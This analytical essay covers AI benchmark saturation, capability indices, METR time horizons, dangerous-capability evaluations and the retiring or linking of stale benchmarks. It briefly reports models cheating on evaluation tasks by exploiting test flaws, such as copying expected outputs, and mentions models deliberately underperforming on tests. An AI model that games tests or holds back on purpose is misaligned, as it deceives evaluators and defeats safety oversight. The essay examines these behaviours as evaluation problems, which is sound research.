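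Some evidence does suggest a slowdown. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The ECI could still rise in that case, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, and much research work has neither. Flat results on real research would matter more to most people than another ECI record. But these results come from one developer's tests, and a general slowdown should also appear at other companies, on tests with room for higher scores and under an unchanged harness. In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could automate its staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks and concluded that they couldn't yet replace its staff. Epoch would have to repeat the same tasks to learn how fast models are improving, because a single trial only measures their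 current ability.

### How soon a real slowdown would show

If the pace of progress halves from 15 points a year to 7.5, the record will be 3.75 points below the old trend after six months and 7.5 points below it after a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3.2 points to either side, so the six-month shortfall is barely larger than the uncertainty about one model.

Epoch also publishes a band that should contain the next record model 90% of the time if the trend continues. The band allows for errors in the index and the usual scatter of models around the trend line. In mid-December 2026, about six months after the last model in the fit, its lower edge is 3.7 points below the trend. The slower path is right at that edge on that date, and since models scatter around any path, the next record model on it would have a roughly even chance of falling outside the band.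 If the band keeps widening at the same rate, its lower edge will be about 4.3 points below the trend after a year, and roughly nine in ten models on the slower path would fall outside it.

A slowdown might be visible sooner than that. The 13 records used to fit the trend typically lie within about 1.2 points of it, much closer than the band allows. If later records stay as close, a halving of the rate of improvement would be visible after about four months. That estimate is probably optimistic, because Epoch fitted the trend to those same records.

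One model below the band is weak evidence of a slowdown, since one in twenty would land there even if the pace had not changed. Two or three in a row from different developers would be much stronger evidence, although a fault in the index could affect them all. A smaller slowdown takes much longer to detect. If the pace dropped by a fifth, from 15 points a year to 12, the average record would take about 20 months to reach the edge of the band.

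A long wait for a new record is another sign of a possible slowdown. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new record came every 53 days on average, and the longest wait was 104 days. Three months without a record is therefore within the normal range, but six months would be unusual. Even then, the public record may have stalled only because companies are restricting access to their best models.

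### Objections to capability indices

The index assumes that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope, and this assumption determines the size of each step on the scale. On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%, but the scores don't show that both required the same improvement in ability.

Replacing the curve with a similar one for every benchmark would probably change the index little. The index could be distorted more if the curves for old and new benchmarks differ in shape. For example, if models improve steadily by 10 points a year but the curves for newer tests wrongly convert that gain to 15, the index will show an acceleration when those tests replace the older ones. The opposite error would produce a false slowdown.

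This is a serious concern for the bend in April 2024, because so many of the benchmarks appeared from that month on, and many of those test the multi-step reasoning that newer models are good at. Growth in METR's task lengths also sped up in 2024, by 40% in October according to Epoch AI, but METR's suite combines sets of short and long tasks too, so the two measures may share a fault. WeirdML shows no acceleration, which fits the objection, though the result is hard to interpret because there is little early data.

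An analyst can test a suspected slowdown by recalculating the index with a different curve, and again with only the benchmarks that existed before the slowdown appeared. If the slowdown disappears in either version, the measurement probably caused it. Changing the curve affects the order of the models much less than the distances between them, so "this year's best model is better than last year's" is a safer claim than "the rate of progress has halved".

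Another objection is that an index made from stale tests will also be stale. Ho and colleagues let every curve rise to 100%, so a faulty answer key makes strong models look weaker than they are. If many of the tests have such faults, the leading models' scores will cluster below 100% and the index will flatten. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had graded one more benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and that it had too little information to judge four others.

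Saturated tests damage the capability scale less than faulty ones do, but they leave it dependent on very few results. In a least-squares fit, a test's weight in placing a model depends on the square of the curve's steepness at that model's score. If a model scores 97% on six tests and 50% on two others, all with the same slope parameter, the two harder tests supply about 96% of the information about its capability. Adding new benchmarks solves the problem only if they are hard enough for the best models and several models take both the old and the new tests.

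Most models score near zero on a new benchmark at first, so their scores give little information about where the steep part of the curve begins. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Before trusting a change in the index, an analyst should count how many benchmarks the leading models can still improve on, then remove benchmarks one at a time to see whether the change depends on any single one.

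Developers also optimise their models for well-known tests. Training for one benchmark has little effect on an average of 41, and Ho and colleagues exclude systems built for a single test. But developers can optimise for mathematics and programming tests in general, which would raise many of the 41 scores together. Such optimisation normally makes progress look faster than it is, so it could hide a real slowdown. If developers shift their effort from the tests in the index to abilities it doesn't cover, progress could also appear to slow when it hasn't. The best check is a test that developers have had no chance to optimise for, either because it is new or because they have never seen its questions.

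A single number can hide uneven progress. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks models to identify places from images, while Gemini models did well on GeoBench. Burnham's earlier analysis of nearly the same data found that two numbers describe most of the variation between models. One measures general ability. The other measures how far a model combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Claude models often show this pattern.

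Separate indices for different fields can show whether an apparent slowdown is limited to one field. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The 6-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress at the recent pace. Someone who followed only OpenAI's coding results could have seen a slowdown in the same month the company set a record in mathematics.

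## Drawing conclusions from a test the strongest models have outgrown

A score near the usable ceiling gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model passes all 40 tasks in a test, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on tasks of that kind is at least 93%. But we can't tell from a test without failures whether the model would fail slightly harder tasks or pass ones ten times as hard.

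This matters most in safety work. Developers test models partly to show that the models can't do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network without human help, and to show that they need an upper bound on what the models can do.

### What a low score can rule out

The usual argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is that it did badly on a test that any model with the ability would do well on. This argument works only if the test is no harder than the dangerous activity and the evaluators got the model's best performance. A poor harness, a small budget or a model that holds back on purpose can also produce a low score.

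A high score on an exam doesn't prove that a model can help with practical work. A model that correctly answers every question in a virology exam may still be no help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass their test 95% of the time, and a model without it 10% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance drops to 1.4%, and if it passes, the chance rises to 70%. Two years later, models have improved so much in general that those without the ability pass 90% of the time. A pass now raises the chance only from 20% to 21%, although the score looks more alarming than before.

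### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ranks models by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this scale. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

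METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Pay skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Where there are no reliable times, use an expert's estimate.
2. Run the model six times on each task, and have reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
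4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human the time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance is one half.

The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a 16-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 16 hours. On tasks they complete, models are usually several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is also partly an average over different tasks. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

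In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, $\beta$ is 1, so the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. The chance of success is then 80% at 4 hours, 67% at 8 hours, 50% at 16 hours and 33% at 32 hours.

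### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and according to a March note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026), none takes more than 30. Suppose the five all took 24 hours and METR estimated the horizon from them alone, with $\beta$ fixed at 1:

| Long tasks passed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 6 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 16 hours |
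| 3 of 5 | 36 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 96 hours |
| 5 of 5 | No finite estimate |

One additional success more than doubles the horizon. The real fit changes less because it also uses the shorter tasks, but according to the March note, the choice of tasks still often shifts results by a factor of 2 in either direction.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't in order to bracket the model's ability. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls the suite "nearly saturated" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.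 She had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, that is more than a year of progress. The lower end of such an interval is also more trustworthy than the upper end. For Mythos Preview, the lower end is 8.5 hours, and the suite has both shorter and longer tasks than that. The upper end, 55 hours, is almost twice the length of the longest task, so it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

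An earlier mistake in the fitting showed how much the curve's shape matters. On 3 March, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, although the model's answers had not changed. The 80% horizons of recent models rose slightly. Both changes would be expected if the penalty had made the curves too flat, because a flatter curve drops below 80% sooner and below 50% later.

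In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian tested another assumption, that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time they take humans increases. Using 26 models and a more flexible curve, he found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold gains.

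By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1, mostly within the flat stretch. It then rose eighteenfold, to 12 hours, in the 14 months to February 2026. Fithian's result suggests that the earlier gain took less improvement than it seemed to, so the flat stretch can't explain away the recent acceleration and, if anything, made it look smaller. But the recent estimates are the noisiest.

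### When a model cheats

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model got it without cheating. Some models get credit by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by finding the expected output and copying it. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

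The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. That is four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress if each doubling takes four months. Only the 11.3-hour figure falls within the range METR considers reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol looks weaker than Mythos Preview on that figure but much stronger on the other two.

A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Someone arguing that the model *can* do long tasks should count such attempts as failures, but someone arguing that it *can't* should not, because the model may have taken a shortcut it didn't need. The 11.3-hour figure doesn't support the claim that the model can't do long tasks, and the other figures are too uncertain to use instead.

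### Higher reliability and real work

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that Mythos Preview outgrew the suite only at the arbitrary level of 50% success, and that there is plenty of headroom left at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, because Mythos Preview's horizon at that level is about 4 hours, within the range covered by the suite's 197 tasks that take less than eight hours. When a model's 50% horizon passes 16 hours, its 80% horizon is the better figure for comparing it with other models.

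Much higher success levels have a different problem. With $\beta$ at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of 51 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%. METR explains that measuring the 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no model can reach 99% at any length.

Reliability is also the wrong thing to measure for some dangers. A criminal who can try again only needs a model that sometimes succeeds, unlike a company that wants to hand over its bookkeeping and needs one that almost never fails. If a model completes an attack 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 66% chance of completing at least one in three attempts.

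Success on test tasks may also overstate what a model can do at work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks can all be scored automatically and involve no other agents, and that very few of them penalize mistakes. METR says much the same about its own tasks, and adds that its human testers, like the models, know little about each project beforehand. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so a "16-hour" task may take much less time on the job.

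OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's real research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve through each pair of numbers gives rough horizons:

| Success level | March 2026 | October 2026 |
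|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Both of October's horizons are far below Mythos Preview's, although OpenAI had newer models by then. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the measured range. Still, those figures are close to Naam's estimate of 16 minutes at OpenAI, which he reached after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and tool errors. He puts Google's figure at about nine minutes and concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart are badly misleading. His criticism is fair for forecasts at 80% but much weaker at 50%, where OpenAI's agents have improved quickly.

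Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work show the same gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capability index.

METR has started to test for this gap. Its pre-release check of Claude Opus 5.5 in September used just five tasks to test capabilities, including a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's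 staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These tasks are hard enough for models to fail, so they can provide upper bounds again. The bounds apply only to the kinds of work tested, and part of the marking now depends on METR staff's opinions.

### A network attack that models can already finish

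Cybersecurity evaluators often use a range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into. The UK government's AI Security Institute built one in which the full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

A single completion shows that the model can carry out this attack. After that, the institute can no longer use the range to argue that the model lacks the ability, but the completion rate can still rise. If every step had the same chance of success and the model had to pass all 32 in a row, finishing 30% of attempts would require a failure rate of 3.7% per step. Finishing 60% would require 1.6%, and finishing 95% would require 0.16%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry one, but over a long chain, small differences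 in reliability per step still produce large differences in the completion rate.

Ten attempts are too few to take advantage of this. If the two checkpoints were equally good, their results would still differ by at least three completions about 26% of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that the newer one is better. Fifty attempts each, with the same completion rates, would have been enough to show that it is better.

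The range is still useful after a model first completes it. Evaluators can record how far failed attempts get and how much time and computing each success takes. They can also add defenders who respond to alerts and measure how often the model gets through unnoticed. Running cheaper models and models that anyone can download would show how quickly the ability spreads beyond a few companies. For public safety, that may matter more than whether the best model completes six attempts or nine.

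None of this gives an upper bound on Mythos Preview's ability to attack networks. Finishing the range also doesn't prove that the model could break into a particular bank, whose network may be larger and better defended.

### How fast progress uses up an early warning

Developers can use early-warning evaluations to avoid discovering a dangerous ability too late. They choose an alert threshold, a score that a model should reach some time before it reaches the capability threshold in the company's safety policy. When a model passes the alert threshold, the developer tests it more closely and works on safeguards. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses this approach. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should leave such margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

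The margin has to cover all the progress that could happen before safeguards are ready:

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{T_{\text{test}}+T_{\text{safeguards}}}{T_{\text{double}}}+\varepsilon$$

$M$ is the margin in doublings of the time horizon, $T_{\text{test}}$ the time between tests, $T_{\text{safeguards}}$ the time needed to build the safeguards, $T_{\text{double}}$ the doubling time, and $\varepsilon$ the measurement error in doublings.

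Suppose a developer decides that a horizon of 32 hours would be dangerous. It tests every three months, needs six months to build safeguards, and allows for a measurement error of one doubling:

| Doubling time | Margin needed | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.3 doublings | 6.6 hours |
| 4 months | 3.3 doublings | 3.4 hours |
| 2 months | 5.5 doublings | 42 minutes |

An alert set at 6.6 hours when progress was slower would come too late at the four-month pace. If the threshold is lowered, more models will trigger the alert. At 42 minutes, nearly every leading model since o1, released in December 2024, would have triggered it, and staff might well start to ignore it. Building safeguards before the alert is triggered would be more useful, since it shortens $T_{\text{safeguards}}$ and so reduces the margin the developer needs.

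The formula also assumes smooth progress. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is an increase of 1.3 doublings in one release, more than a third of the margin in the middle row.

An alert threshold works only if the test can still measure improvement beyond that threshold. If the alert is set at 90% on a benchmark whose usable ceiling is 92%, a model that passes it may be just short of the dangerous level or far above it. The near-threshold indicator should therefore trigger before any model reaches the alert threshold.

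### What developers do when a test can no longer reassure them

When no test is informative, a developer has to find another way to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, so they no longer helped to rule out the next safety level. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that three months of work on tools and scaffolding could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher.

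People who use a model every day notice weaknesses that no benchmark measures, so the survey is real evidence. But it covered only 16 people, all of whom work for the company whose model is under review. Even if they had been chosen at random, up to 17% of the staff could have held the opposite view.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that the model, then unreleased, had reached its safety policy's Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September it classified the model at that level. To make the August statement, OpenAI did not need to have shown that Astra could do everything the Critical level describes.

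This kind of precautionary classification makes sense when missing a danger would be far worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. If it would be 50 times as bad, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2%. In the earlier example, a model that failed the fresh test had a 1.4% chance of having the dangerous ability, so the developer could reasonably leave the safeguards out. A model that passed the outgrown test had a 21% chance, so the developer should add them, even though the test provided almost no information.

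Critics can fairly reply that this replaces measurement with judgement. "Cannot rule out" is true of any model if the tests are poor enough, so a developer could use the phrase to avoid building better tests or to make a product sound powerful. Unneeded safeguards also do harm, such as refusing requests from legitimate security researchers. And if every new model is put in the top category by default, the category no longer distinguishes between models.

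Much of the judgement was there already, though. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. The policies often use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and most leave room for discretion over major steps such as pausing development. If the threshold is vague, even a clear test score leaves much of the decision to judgement.

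A dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard the question can be even with good access. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the claim. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

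If the 80% applies to the extra pace, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is slightly below the threshold, but the uncertainty extends well above and below it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra as thinking that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August statement could still have been correct when it was made, since METR's estimate is for October.

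Outsiders can't easily check either position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

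The criticism that a developer has replaced measurement with judgement is therefore stronger when the judgement keeps a model below a threshold than when it moves the model above one. If OpenAI was wrong about Astra, it applied unnecessary safeguards, whereas if Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6 or its August models, it went without safeguards that its own policy called for. Either developer could make its judgement easier to test by stating in advance which result would change it.

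## Repairing, replacing or retiring a stale benchmark

The maintainer of a stale benchmark can keep it, demote it to a basic check, repair its questions, add harder ones, replace it or retire it. Options later in this list generally take more work and do more damage to the record of past scores, so a maintainer should choose the first one that deals with the fault.

| Choice | Finding that leads to it |
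|---|---|
| Keep | The leading models differ by more than chance, and an audit finds few faults |
| Demote to a basic check | The leading models pass nearly all the sound questions, and people still rely on the skill |
| Repair | Faulty questions hold scores down or hide differences between models |
| Add harder questions | The questions are sound and the skill still matters, but the best models have too few left to solve |
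| Replace | Many answers have leaked, or the skill now calls for a different kind of task |
| Retire | Nobody needs the skill measured any more, or the test assumes something false about how people use models |

Before repairing a benchmark, the maintainer should divide the best score by the usable ceiling to see how much room for improvement the repair would leave. With a ceiling of 62%, a best score of 60% would become 97%, so the repair would correct the scores but the maintainer would need a replacement straight away.

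### Published grounds for retirement

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to stop using a benchmark on current and future models: saturation, leaked answers, lopsided data, many labelling errors, a task that no longer matters, an assumption that no longer holds, and words or labels whose meaning has changed. Data is lopsided if, for example, nearly every case in a fault-detection test is normal, so a model that always answers "normal" scores well.

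Some of these faults need only partial deprecation, which means updating the benchmark. A maintainer can remove leaked questions or rebalance the data. If the task is obsolete or the test relies on a false assumption, maintainers usually have to retire the whole test. For example, the "needle in a haystack" test asks a model to find a single fact in a long text, but real document searches often require finding several facts and reasoning about them. Correcting individual questions wouldn't fix that mismatch.

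San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds in their paper and want the criteria to work like case law, with precedents building up over time. That approach is reasonable for judging whether a task still matters, but it lets maintainers put off a decision about saturation for years. A numerical rule fixed in advance, such as the red warning at a rescaled score of 93%, would be harder to ignore.

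The paper recommends that whoever deprecates a benchmark publish a report with the reasons, a timetable, an alternative and advice on reading old results. Its sample report for the original SWE-bench cites a real review that filtered out 68.3% of the samples. The report's timetable is fictional, with the deprecation announced in May 2025 and taking effect in November, and its recommended alternative is SWE-bench Verified. Three months after that November date, OpenAI's audit found the serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified. A deprecation notice should therefore include a date for checking whether the recommended alternative is still sound.

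San Joaquin and colleagues also want governments, industry bodies or public-interest groups to be able to deprecate a benchmark, with a right of appeal for its makers. They argue that AI companies have little reason to drop tests on which their own models do well. Companies may also be tempted to drop tests on which a competitor does better. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro while a competitor had the higher score. Both incentives are good reasons for an outside body to decide.

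The proposal to discourage the use of deprecated benchmarks through compliance rules, even by blocking access to models tested on them, goes too far. Publishing an old test's score beside a new one does no harm, and other researchers may need the old score to connect the two versions.

### Keeping a trend across versions

To connect two versions of a benchmark, an evaluator runs the same models on both. Suppose three models score 80%, 90% and 95% on the old version and 20%, 36% and 54% on the new one. Their odds of success all fall by a factor of about 16, although their scores drop by different amounts (60, 54 and 41 points). The first model's odds are 4 to 1 on the old version and 1 to 4 on the new one, a factor of 16. The second model's odds are 9 to 1 on the old version and 9 to 16 on the new one, also a factor of 16. The third model's odds fall by a factor of 16.2.

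On the log-odds scale, dividing the odds by 16 means subtracting about 2.77. The S-shaped curve predicts a constant shift of this kind when both versions have the same slope $k$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=k\,(D_{\text{new}}-D_{\text{old}})$$

A fourth model scores 80% on the new version, so its odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 16 gives 64 to 1, or about 98.5% on the old version.

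| Model | Old version | New version | Log-odds on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 1.39 |
| Second | 90% | 36% | 2.20 |
| Third | 95% | 54% | 2.94 |
| Fourth | 98.5% (predicted) | 80% | 4.16 |

On the old version, the gains would have been 10, 5 and 3.5 points, which looks like a slowdown. In log-odds the gains are 0.81, 0.75 and 1.2, so the last was the largest. If each version has 100 questions, the fourth model leads the third by 26 questions on the new version but by only three or four on the old one, which is too few to be statistically significant.

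The shift is also an estimate. With 100 independent questions per version, it can be estimated from these three models' results only to within about ±0.46 at 95% confidence. So the fourth model's score on the old version could be anywhere from 97.6% to 99%, not counting the error in its own result.

### When the link fails

If the new version has a different slope, the shift changes from model to model. In the example, halving the slope while keeping the first model at 20% would put the other two at 27% and 35%, with shifts of 2.77, 3.18 and 3.55. An evaluator can then fit a straight line relating the two sets of log-odds instead of using one constant, though three models are too few to test whether the line is right.

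A change in the mix of skills is a bigger problem, because no single conversion between old and new scores suits every model. Lee ranks GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 overall but below it on software engineering. If the old version mostly tested mathematics and the new one mostly tested programming, the score shift measured on Astra would be too large for Claude. Using linking models from several developers would reveal this difference.

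Leaked answers distort the link in a similar way. Suppose the third model would have scored 90% on the old version, but memorised answers raised its score to 95%. It would still score 36% on the new version, so its shift would be 3.5 instead of 2.77. The evaluator should drop the leaked questions or choose models trained before the questions became public.

Models that score 0% or 100% on either version can't serve as links, because their log-odds are infinite.

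A repaired benchmark needs a different conversion, in which the evaluator first divides the old scores by the usable ceiling. With a ceiling of 62%, old scores of 30% and 60% correspond to 48% and 97% on a corrected version of equal difficulty. These are shifts of 0.8 and 3.0 in log-odds, so applying the weaker model's shift to the stronger model would badly underestimate the stronger model's score.

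Scores from different versions of FrontierMath are easy to mix up. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% on the corrected Tier 4 with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. The date of the Opus 4.5 score suggests it comes from the old version. If so, Opus 4.5 might have scored up to 16% on sound problems, and most of the jump would still be real. A more tempting mistake is to use GPT-5.5's scores to link the two versions. The 40% on the old version came from the Pro edition, while the score of about 75% on the corrected version came from the standard edition, which is a different model.

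Rerunning older models on a corrected benchmark lets readers compare their scores with those of newer models. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI added scores on the corrected version for some notable earlier models. Maintainers should rerun older models promptly, because nobody can test them once their developers withdraw them.

Some repairs don't require running the models again. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one problem and could re-mark the answers it had saved, according to a change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Deleting a faulty question is also easy, since the maintainer can recalculate every past score without it. But if auditors examined only the questions that models failed, deleting the faulty ones inflates the scores, because any faulty questions that models passed stay in the test.

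### How long a replacement lasts

FrontierMath Tier 4 was very hard at first. In July 2025, the best model scored 6.3% and most leading models scored zero, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem no AI had solved before and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, about 14 months after the July 2025 scores.

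The best score on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the game-based ARC-AGI-3, rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

The corrected version of Tier 4 lasted three months, from 12 June to 12 September. Correcting the answers made the test easier to finish, so it did not extend the benchmark's useful life. The repair was still worth doing because scores would probably have stalled near 62% without it, and many people would have taken that for the limit of AI in mathematics.

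A maintainer who replaces a test every 14 months also has to link each new version to the last, and the linking errors accumulate. If each link is as imprecise as the one in the worked example, the total error after four replacements is about 0.9 in log-odds in either direction, which is more than the difference between scores of 80% and 90%. Running a few old models on every new version, as long as they still score above zero, would reduce the number of links needed to compare distant versions.

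### What a new benchmark has to give up

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that the usual design for reasoning tests no longer works. These tests use only text, take an expert a few hours at most, are easy to grade, and consist of tasks on which experts still beat AI. A new test has to give up at least one of these features, which usually makes it more expensive.

Moving beyond text-only questions is the easiest option. At a staff outing, Epoch's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The top models got about 40% right. Limited trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour, though Epoch had no strong human baseline. One person can make such a test in a week, so it doesn't matter much if it goes stale within a year.

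The other remedies have larger costs:

| Remedy | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling refresh | New questions and a linking run for every edition | Models improve faster than the questions get harder |
| Harder questions | Experts' time to write and check them | Few people can spot a wrong answer |
| Longer tasks | Computing time for each attempt | Too few tasks and runs to compare models |
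| Expert grading | Judges' time for each attempt | Judges disagree, and their standards drift |
| Open-ended optimisation | A reliable scoring program and computing time | Nobody knows the best possible score |
| Unsolved problems | Specialists' pay and large budgets | Most models score zero, and published solutions leak |

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing questions or rotating hidden subsets. This protects against leaks, but it doesn't guarantee that a test can separate the best models, as LiveBench's tightly clustered scores show.

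Benchmarks with longer tasks currently leave more room for scores to improve. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, gives models weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56% in July 2026. On SWE-Marathon, which also tests long programming jobs, the best of nine models scored 26%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. But length alone does little to keep scores from rising quickly. On GraphWalks, which tests whether models can keep track of a very long input, earlier models scored below 40% and Claude Mythos Preview jumped to 80%.

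Expert grading is most practical where experts already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions using the same criteria they used for students. Epoch suggests trying the same with conference papers, law review articles and short-story contests. These would test work that no answer key can cover, but each attempt yields very little data. If a model submits 20 papers to a conference and five are accepted, the standard error of its acceptance rate is about 10 percentage points. The reviewers would also have to agree to the extra work.

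Optimisation tasks have no pass mark. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can train another model, and AlgoTune measures how much it can speed up numerical programs. Epoch expects such tests to remain relevant in some sense for as long as resources are limited. Scores can still level off. A program already near the fastest possible speed can't improve much, but nobody knows what that speed is, so an observer can't tell whether the program has little room left to improve or the models aren't capable of improving it further. Unlike most benchmark scores, though, a speed-up has a natural unit.

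Narrower tests are still useful alongside these expensive ones. When a model fails at a real job, the result doesn't show why. Epoch argues that reasoning tests can help determine whether the model was unable to think through a problem along the way.

### Tests made of unsolved problems

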